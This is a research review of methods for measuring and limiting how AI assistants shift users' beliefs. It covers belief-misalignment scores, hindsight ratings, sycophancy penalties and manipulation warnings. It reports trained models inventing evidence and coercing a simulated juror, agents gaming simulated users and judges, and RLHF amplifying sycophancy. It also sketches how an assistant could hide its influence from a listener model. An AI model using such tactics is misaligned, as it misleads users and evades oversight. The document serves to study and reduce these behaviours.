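Misalignment is (0 − 2) / 3 = −0.67, which correctly shows that the buyer learned the truth. Regret is (2 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 2, close to the top of its usual range in this task, so it makes the honest seller look very deceptive.

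Much of that regret comes from unsteady readings of the buyer's beliefs. The seller's first message said that the neighbourhood was quiet, but in the second reading the buyer disbelieves this, perhaps because the buyer had just asked for a livelier area. The buyer's belief in the backyard also disappears before the seller has mentioned it, then returns. With steady readings, only the beliefs about the garage and the basement would have changed, and regret would have been 0.67. Misalignment is unaffected because the intermediate readings cancel out.

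Errors in the first and last readings still affect the misalignment score, as another of the paper's examples shows. A charity worker seeking a donation never mentions that the charity lacks a dedicated team and has not yet helped 100 children. None of the worker's sentences is plainly false, so a count of deceptive messages gives 0. Misalignment is 0.25, but the paper's belief readings don't support Abdulhai and colleagues' claim that it detected the omissions. The donor already had both facts wrong at the start, so the worker's silence about them added nothing to the score. The score rose because the last reading recorded the donor as wrong about two other facts, including a planned community kitchen that the worker had talked about throughout.

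Belief misalignment therefore does not register an omission that leaves a false belief in place. An assistant that reassures someone about a dangerous sleeping aid she already trusts would score 0, the same as if it had said nothing. To count the reassurance, a developer would have to compare her final belief with the one she would have held otherwise.

Because the score divides by the number of messages, training on it could also reward padding. A seller who gives the buyer two new false beliefs in four messages scores 0.5, but one who does the same in ten messages scores 0.2.

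### Do people see deception where the scores do?

Abdulhai and colleagues also simulated a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker seeking donations, and two players bargaining over books, hats and balls. Twenty annotators rated 60 conversations, 15 from each of the four tasks, for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each automatic score correlated with their ratings.

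| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages judged false | 0.609 |
| Average rating of deceptiveness by a model | 0.584 |

With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the small lead over regret could be due to chance. Regret may also have done well because the speakers in these tasks often gained by misleading, so a large change in belief was often a bad sign. It would probably do worse with an assistant that mostly informs people.

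The ratings support using misalignment as a measure of deception, but they provide no evidence about how much the conversations would have changed a person's beliefs. The annotators judged conversations between models, and nobody asked them to play the buyer and report what they believed.

Other results cast some doubt on the score even as a measure of deception. When the researchers told a large Llama model to lie about the house, its misalignment score fell from 0.68 to 0.47. When they told it to be honest, the score rose to 0.75. The researchers suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie and that the honest prompt led to excessive caveats. The score may also partly reflect errors in reading the buyer's beliefs.

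### Training the seller

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 9,700 dialogue pairs and tested it on another 2,400. They used several training methods, including the PPO algorithm from the recommender simulation and KTO from Williams and colleagues' study. The table gives the main results, with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
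|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama tuned to follow instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating example conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitating a filtered set of examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO for low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO lowered misalignment from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.11. The paper describes this as a 77.6% reduction in deception, as does *Deception in Dialogue*, a retitled version listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR.

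The percentage is hard to interpret as a share of deception removed, because 0 on the rescaled measure doesn't mean "no deception". Before rescaling, scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers rescaled this range linearly to 0–1, a conversation that left the buyer exactly as wrong as before would score 0.67. The instruction-tuned seller's 0.49 would correspond to −0.27 per message, and the trained seller's 0.11 to −0.84. On this reading, both sellers left buyers better informed on average, and training made the seller more informative, which is a good result.

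The seller's task reward was 0.40, about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned model's 0.53, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that the seller improved without significant sacrifice to task performance. They may discount the difference because rewards varied widely between conversations, but averages vary much less than individual rewards. Even with only 100 conversations per model, a gap of 0.13 would be about four standard errors. Some loss is probably unavoidable, since a seller who stops misleading buyers should persuade fewer of them to view a house that doesn't suit them.

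However, the penalty may not have caused the drop. The seller trained with KTO for task reward alone also scored 0.40, so something else about this training seems to have hurt performance. Imitating filtered examples, presumably those with low misalignment, lowered the score to 0.25 without reducing task reward. This may be the most attractive result in the table for a developer who cares about both.

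A shift penalty has to balance an assistant's usefulness against its influence, and the experiment provides little evidence about that balance. Judging by the models' labels, only one KTO version was trained for both usefulness and low misalignment, and it did about as well on each as the version trained for low misalignment alone.

The task also avoided most of the difficulties of ordinary chat. It involved five independent facts, each with a known answer, and no opinions or preferences. The researchers note that in real life a true statement can mislead, as when a buyer hears that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. They left out such connections between facts because annotators would have found the resulting deception hard to judge. Finally, the seller learned to inform a simulated buyer whose beliefs were estimated by another model, so no real person's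 beliefs entered the reward or the test.

### Rewarding belief change

The later paper *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* shows what can happen when training rewards a model for shifting a simulated listener's beliefs. In its main experiment, one model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, and another played a juror. After each of three speeches, the juror stated a probability of guilt, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the total rise in that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easy to identify.

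Before training, the smaller of two Qwen models raised a stubborn juror's belief from 10% by an average of 49 points, and the larger raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. In one theft case, the prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although the court's records end in 1913. After training, both models also invented more claims on Abdulhai and colleagues' house and nutrition tasks, which they had not been trained on.

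The prosecutors also learned to tell the juror what to believe, for instance by announcing that the evidence put the probability of guilt above 90%. The study calls this "belief coercion". Along with inventing and distorting evidence, it was among the tactics most strongly associated with a rise in the juror's estimate of the probability of guilt. Logical argument was also associated with a rise.

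Some of these tactics may work better on the simulated juror than on people. In one version, the juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so inventing evidence was bound to work. And a model that has to output a probability may simply repeat one from the text it was just given. An assistant under a shift penalty could exploit the same weakness to hide its influence, by arguing hard for a conclusion and then adding that none of this need change the user's opinion. If the listener model simply accepted that last statement, its estimates would show no shift.

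The researchers also tried teaching the prosecutor to recognize invented evidence. Its accuracy became almost perfect, but the reward still favoured misleading and coercive tactics, and the prosecutor used about as many of them as before.

### Reading openness from answer probabilities

A developer can read the listener's beliefs from the probabilities it gives to possible answers, instead of having it state a number. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, using a training method called PROBE-RPO to make a model more persuasive.

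The listener is a Qwen model with a hidden reason for resisting. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer must convince the head of critical care to adopt a new procedure for detecting sepsis. The head of critical care doubts the trials behind the procedure and also fears that a change would reopen the review of two past complications. The persuading model has to discover why he is resisting.

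After each of the listener's replies, a program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds three yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is becoming more open to the proposal. For each question k, the program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the listener's next word and calculates

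s_k = P(yes) − P(no)

The average of the three, B_t, runs from −1 for a closed listener to 1 for an open one. The program then discards the copy, and neither side sees the questions. The persuader's reward for the turn is (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2. If its message raises B from −0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.3. Over a conversation these rewards add up to (B_T − B_0) / 2, where T is the last turn, so the persuader gains nothing by drawing the conversation out. The persuader also receives a reward for the listener's final decision and for the quality of its strategy, which another model scores.

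On 120 new scenarios, a small Qwen model trained this way won full acceptance 52.5% of the time. The same model trained without the openness reward did so 35.8% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models tested, 25.8%. Most of the improvement came from listeners who would otherwise have stayed undecided. The trained model also won over listeners not used in its training, persuading GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of a smaller set of scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. All the listeners were models, so the study does not establish that people would find it more persuasive.

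The readings seem to contain useful information about where a conversation is heading, but they are not the same as agreement. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on openness, the best model left listeners just as open on average, at 0.67, but won full acceptance only 30% of the time. Openness and acceptance also responded to different things, even within one simulated listener. Questions about the listener's concerns came with the largest gains in measured openness but had no clear link with acceptance. Practical details, such as who would do what by when, helped acceptance most and openness least.

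### Turning the reward into a cost

A developer who can read a listener's openness after every turn could also penalize an assistant for changing it. Liu and colleagues' general formula gives each question a plus or minus sign. A question about whether the listener feels pressured could have a minus sign, so the persuader would lose reward whenever the pressure rose. They suggest this as a way to penalize manipulation, but all their experiments used the three questions with plus signs. Nobody appears to have tested the signal as a penalty.

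Reversing the sign of the openness reward would not by itself produce a shift penalty. An assistant that lost reward for making users more open to a proposal would gain reward for making them less open, and would learn to talk them out of it. The developer would need to charge for distance from a baseline:

cost = λ · | B_T − B_base |

where B_base is the reading expected without the assistant's influence, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The baseline then matters in a way that it doesn't in PROBE-RPO. When training compares several conversations that start from the same situation, a signed reward ranks them identically whatever the starting point, because subtracting the same number from each changes nothing. With an absolute distance, the starting point can decide which conversation wins. If two conversations end at 0.1 and 0.5, the first costs less with a baseline of 0 and the second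 costs less with a baseline of 0.6.

The developer would also have to change the questions, because penalizing an assistant for understanding a user's worries would make it a worse listener. For example, the program could ask the simulated user whether the sleeping aid is safe to take every night, and read the probability of "yes".

The readings are also nearly all-or-nothing. In Liu and colleagues' data, 83% were above 0.95 or below −0.95. Such readings can show when a listener has changed sides, but if someone's support for a policy moved from 60 to 70 points, the reading might stay near 1 and the penalty near 0. Most of the shifts that researchers have measured in people are about that small, so penalizing them would require questions or listener models that produce readings that change more gradually.

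### When the listener is spared and people are not

Simulated listeners differ from people in ways that training can exploit. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a model may learn to win a simulator's approval instead of completing its task, and proposes training the simulator to behave more like people. With a shift penalty, the assistant would learn whatever keeps the simulated listener's beliefs from shifting, which may not work on people.

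This can happen even if the prediction errors are random. Suppose an assistant can choose among 12 replies with equal rewards. Their true effects on people have an SD of 3 points, and the listener model's predictions have independent errors with an SD of 4. The predicted effects then have an SD of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Choosing the reply with the lowest prediction lowers the predicted shift by an average of 1.63 SDs, or 8.2 points. The true shift falls by only 9/25 of that, or 2.9 points, because the assistant mostly selects replies whose effect the model underestimates. Training searches much more widely, so the gap would probably grow.

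Researchers have observed similar gaps in other kinds of training. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system for generating practice tasks for AI agents, one agent trained with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied. Its training reward stayed high while its real ability declined, apparently because it had found phrasings that reliably drew favourable responses from that simulator. An agent trained with a more varied version of the simulator did not decline. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to get high scores from a small judge model by using very long replies, needless reassurance and word-for-word repetition. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was not used in training.

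A developer could therefore check a penalized assistant with a second listener model that wasn't used in its training. In the example with 12 replies, a second model with independent errors would give the correct average reduction of 2.9 points. But two models may share some of their mistakes. If the second model's errors were as large as the first's and had a correlation of 0.5 with them, the measured reduction would be 5.5 points, nearly twice the real one. Chen and colleagues found that language models gave more weight to signs of credibility than people did when judging whether an argument had changed someone's mind. A penalized assistant might learn to stop mentioning experts while still persuading people in other ways, and a second listener model could also fail to detect this.

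Only a test with people would show whether the trained seller informs buyers better or has just learned to exploit the listener model. The house task would suit a first test, because the facts are known and viewing an imaginary house does no harm. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk to the original seller or the trained one, then pay them for each fact about the house they got right. The listener model would read the same conversations and estimate what each person believed. If training had worked, people who talked to the trained seller would know more about the house, and the model's estimates of their beliefs would be about equally accurate for both sellers. If the seller had learned to exploit the model, the estimates would show a much larger gain in knowledge than people's answers did. A few questions about features outside the reward, such as the state of the roof, would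 show whether the seller had shifted its deception to those features.

For opinions, researchers would ask for ratings before and after the chat and compare the average shifts under the two versions. This costs less than most such comparisons because exploitation can leave a large gap. If changes in ratings had an SD of 22 points, as in the earlier calculation, distinguishing a real reduction of 8.2 points from one of 2.9 would take about 280 conversations per version. At the British rate of pay, the talking time would cost around £1,600 in total. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show roughly when the predicted and real shifts began to diverge, and the developer could then go back to an earlier version.

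## Can unwanted influence be reduced without estimating the shift?

Training against a listener model can teach an assistant to exploit that model's errors. Developers could avoid this by leaving estimates of users' beliefs out of the reward. They could instead show raters what a reply led to before asking for a rating, penalize the assistant for agreeing with false claims, or leave the assistant unchanged and warn users during the chat.

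### Rating with hindsight

Someone who rates advice straight after a chat has to guess how well it will work out, and the chat itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing the rater a simulated outcome first. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Buying it is worth 1 to her, buying a set without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If she thinks there is a probability b that the cheapest set on offer has 8K, she expects it to be worth

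b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1

Suppose the television doesn't have 8K, and she starts out 50% confident that it does. If the assistant falsely tells her it does and her confidence rises to 95%, her expected value from buying it rises from 0 to 0.9, so she has reason to rate the chat highly. A rater who sees the delivered television gives a score of −1, however confident she was when she ordered it. With this rater, the false assurance affects the score only by making her more likely to buy the wrong television.

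In training, a language model plays a customer who reads the chat and chooses one of three products or none. A "world model", also a language model, generates the outcome. The simulated customer then picks which of two shops gave better service, and the assistant trains on these comparisons.

The world model can make mistakes without restoring the incentive to mislead, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said. If it wrongly output 8K in a fifth of cases, buying the unsuitable set would still be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. The world model therefore shouldn't take the chat as input. But the rater does read the chat, so the assistant could still get a better rating by being charming.

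Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. The assistant could see eight features of every option, but the customer could learn them only by asking. The table shows the shopping results for a small Llama-2 model. A larger Llama model played the customer and, except in one row, simulated the outcomes. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

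| Training | Customer satisfaction | True value to customer |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rated straight after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, rated with hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, rated straight after the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, rated with hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the assistant was trained with PPO on ordinary ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, because that is the only result that scores below zero. Training on hindsight ratings made the average value positive, even when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes.

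The researchers then tested two versions of a Llama-3 model with 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other trained with hindsight. The participants shopped for products that had to meet assigned requirements, and received replies written in advance. Right after the chat, they rated the first version 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

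This is some of the best evidence that a change in training can prevent false beliefs in real people. The study didn't measure what participants believed, but someone who returns a television because it lacks 8K presumably thought it had 8K. However, the comparison was with a model that training on immediate ratings had made worse. The study didn't include the original model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement goes beyond undoing that damage.

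Hindsight corrects only the beliefs that the outcome reveals to be false. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant told her that only a $950 model met her requirement, although a $770 model also did. She bought the more expensive one, and because its racks were adjustable, nothing in the outcome contradicted what she had been told. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to "partial hindsight", which covers only the purchased item. They also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals everything but is seldom available in real life.

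People in the human study who bought nothing got no further information, so an assistant could talk someone out of a good purchase and no outcome would reveal it. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' simulation similarly learned to talk users out of trips. Many beliefs also never lead to an outcome that the user will see. If an assistant wrongly persuades a woman to support a congestion charge, she won't receive a product that reveals the mistake.

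### When the rater's preferences have changed

The theory behind hindsight ratings assumes that a chat can change what the user expects but not what the user prefers. The simulated customer in training likewise has a stated requirement that the assistant can't alter. Real customers can change their minds about what they need. If an assistant convinces a customer that 3D films matter more than resolution, and the television she buys plays 3D films, in hindsight she will judge that she got what she now wants.

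Carroll and colleagues describe a more serious case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about health, because this satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

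Hindsight would help if the simulation ran long enough to include an illness that Alice regrets even with her new preferences. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from cutting a simulation short shrinks as the simulation gets longer, but their proof doesn't cover preferences that change during it. If Alice thinks the pleasure was worth the illness, her rating will reward the assistant for having changed her preferences.

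A simulated Alice with her original preferences could judge the outcome instead. This would avoid the problem but bring back lock-in. Hindsight ratings can therefore discourage influence that people later regret, but they leave open what to do about influence that people come to endorse.

### Charging for agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human feedback makes an assistant agree more often with users' false beliefs, and what penalty would prevent the increase.

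They start from the usual objective, the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. If training could reach the best possible policy, it would multiply the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescale the results to add up to 1:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the original model's replies. (The paper's β is the inverse of this one.) Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with it and 0 for any other, and let p be the share of the original model's replies that agree. If m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing replies and m₀ the average among the rest, the share that agrees after training is

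p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

This is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The same condition can be written as a covariance, calculated over the original model's replies:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

Training makes agreement more common if agreeing replies tend to have larger weights. When training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average rewards of agreeing and other replies is enough to predict whether this will happen. With stronger training, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can affect the result more than the average reward does.

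To cancel the increase, Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed charge c from the reward of every agreeing reply:

c = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. Among all policies that agree no more often than the original model did, the policy trained with the penalty is provably the closest in KL divergence to the one that training would otherwise have produced. The penalty therefore disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible.

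Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds, and the original model can give three kinds of reply. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.176.

| Reply | Reward | Original share | After training | After training with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.6 | 80% | 41% | 80% |
| Mild agreement | 0.5 | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Rousing agreement | 1.0 | 2% | 56% | 19% |

The average reward for agreement is 0.55, less than the 0.6 for a correction, but training still raises the share of agreeing replies from 20% to 59% because of the rare rousing ones. The penalty brings that share back to 20%.

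The reward model learns to favour agreement from people's comparisons of replies. Whether it favours agreement on average depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one, which can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model will favour corrections on average.

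Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote a prompt judges the replies, because that person is likely to share the misconception. If so, this is another reason to get ratings from independent annotators rather than ordinary users.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers had models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of several thousand prompts, most of which pushed towards a wrong answer. Three public reward models scored the replies. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scored of several replies made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Some of the difference in reward may come from style, since telling a model to agree probably also made its replies warmer.

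The researchers did not train a model with their penalty. The closest test is an earlier one, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's activations and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. An assistant then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the program kept the one with the highest adjusted reward. As the number of candidates grew, selecting by the ordinary reward made the comments depend more on whether the user had said they liked the poem, while selecting by the adjusted reward made them depend less on it. The study only selected among replies, which is a milder test of the probe than reinforcement learning would be.

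### Does less agreement mean less shift?

Penalizing agreement would leave much of the influence in place even if the agreement detector were perfect. In the antibiotics example, the penalty keeps agreement at its original 20%, but it lowers the probability of every agreeing reply by the same factor, so it does not stop training from favoring rousing replies over other agreeing ones. Rousing replies rise from 10% of agreeing replies before training to 94% after.

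Suppose mild agreement leaves the user's false belief 2 points stronger than it would otherwise have been, and rousing agreement leaves it 12 points stronger. Averaged over all conversations, the original model's agreeing replies strengthen the belief by 0.6 points. Training raises this average to 6.8 points without the charge and to 2.3 points with it. The charge prevents most of the increase, but agreement still strengthens the belief nearly four times as much as it did originally, even though it is no more common. A shift penalty with accurate predictions would penalize the rousing reply six times as heavily as the mild one.

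A reply can also shift a user's beliefs without agreeing with her. If she believes that antibiotics cure colds, an assistant might tell her that they don't but that large doses of zinc always do. This corrects one false belief and creates another, but the penalty for agreeing with false claims doesn't apply. It also wouldn't apply if she had asked an open question about colds, because she would have stated no belief to agree with. The penalty doesn't cover opinions either, because it needs prompts whose claims are known to be false.

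Agreeing with a user sometimes hardly changes their beliefs. A user who is certain that the moon landings were faked may be just as certain whether the assistant agrees or changes the subject. A developer may still want to discourage the agreement because it is untrue. The penalty works best against reassurance that stops a person from reconsidering a mistake, which is also the kind of influence that belief misalignment does not capture.

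### Warning the user during the chat

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried to protect the user without changing the assistant, using a chat window called DISARM that labels manipulative replies. After the assistant's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply classifies the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary keeps count over the whole chat.

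The researchers randomly assigned 488 American adults to chat with or without these warnings. All of them asked the same assistant for everyday advice. It was a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from the PUPPET experiment. Participants sent at least seven messages and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. They gave the other ratings in the table, on a scale from 1 to 7, before the researchers revealed the assistant's aim.

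| Measure | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the harmful belief | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence in own rating | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Assistant had good intentions | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Assistant was capable | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Advice was biased | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Intend to act on the advice | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The warnings reduced the average shift by 12 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 16), after allowing for differences between topics. This reduction is about as large as the effect of the most persuasive commercial models in the British experiments on political issues.

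Smith and colleagues describe this difference as a 78% reduction, but that percentage is less certain than the difference in points. Participants chose from topics on which their first ratings had been low, so regression to the mean would raise the second ratings in both groups. If it added 3 points to each group's shift, the real shifts would be 12.3 and 0.3 points, and the warnings would have prevented nearly all of the influence. But people who had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them could easily guess which answer the researchers expected, and some may have reported less change than they felt.

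The warnings made people more suspicious, but warned people seldom challenged the assistant's motives. Of 1,927 messages from the warned group, 40.5% offered no resistance, 28.4% argued with the content, and only 4.6% confronted the assistant about its intentions or manipulation. The researchers did not code the other group's messages, so we can't tell how much the warnings changed people's replies. They also asked everyone what the assistant had been trying to achieve, but used the answers only for exploratory analysis. The higher ratings for bias are therefore the main evidence that warned people recognized the influence.

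The experiment shows the effect of accurate warnings, because the labels came from the assistant's own plan. Before each reply, the program had the assistant choose its tactic and aim, which DISARM then displayed. An outside developer would not have that information about an assistant that manipulates covertly, and an assistant that learned to influence people through training on ratings may have no such plan.

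When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49).

False alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most replies are presumably harmless. Suppose one reply in 100 is manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the others. For every 1,000 replies, it would give about 8 correct warnings and 50 false ones. Nobody in the experiment received warnings about an honest assistant, so we don't know whether people would also reject good advice that came with a warning. If they did, false warnings would do harm, for example by stopping someone from learning the truth about antibiotics.

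Labels for manipulative tactics also miss influence that uses none, such as a calm but one-sided selection of facts.

Warnings could also improve the ratings used in training, though nobody appears to have tried this. Warned participants rated the advice less helpful (3.7 versus 4.7). If raters saw the tags, manipulative replies would probably receive less reward. Unlike hindsight, this wouldn't require waiting for an outcome or simulating one, but it would still need a reliable detector.

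### Compared with a shift penalty

| Approach | What the developer needs | Main cost | What a test before release could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Simulated decisions and outcomes | More computation for every rated chat | Whether people choose what suits them |
| Agreement charge | Prompts with known false beliefs and an agreement detector | One extra score per reply | How often the assistant endorses those beliefs |
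| Warnings | A detector that works from the text | Interruptions and lost trust | Whether warned people shift less, and whether they still accept good advice |
| Shift penalty | Opinions before and after chats, a user model and a baseline | Paid conversations on every topic tracked | Whether predicted shifts match measured ones |

The agreement penalty takes the least work to use and check. A developer can run a fixed set of prompts through each new version of the assistant and use a detector to count the agreeing replies, without recruiting participants. The count is weak evidence of how the assistant responds to prompts unlike those in the set, and the detector may misclassify some replies.

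Hindsight ratings need more computation. Liang and colleagues used four graphics processors to run the model that played the customer, and generating the comparisons took more than two days. Checking the result with 200 people cost only $220, or $1.10 each, because the purchases could be scored automatically and each session took five minutes. That price depends on having tasks with a right answer. To check advice about whether to leave a job, researchers would have to wait months or trust the simulation.

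DISARM's half-hour sessions cost about $3,400 in total, at $14 an hour. About 60 people per group would be enough to detect a 12-point effect, but testing for harm to good advice would probably require many more, because that effect might be only a few points.

A shift penalty needs the most data, and its baseline requires value judgments that the other approaches partly avoid, but it can penalize influence that they miss. For example, the rousing case for the congestion charge might contain only true statements, answer a user who had no opinion yet, and use no tactic that a detector would recognize. The agreement charge would then be zero, no warning would appear, and no outcome would lead the user to change her rating. Her support would still be 9 points above the baseline, and only the shift penalty would lower the reward for that.
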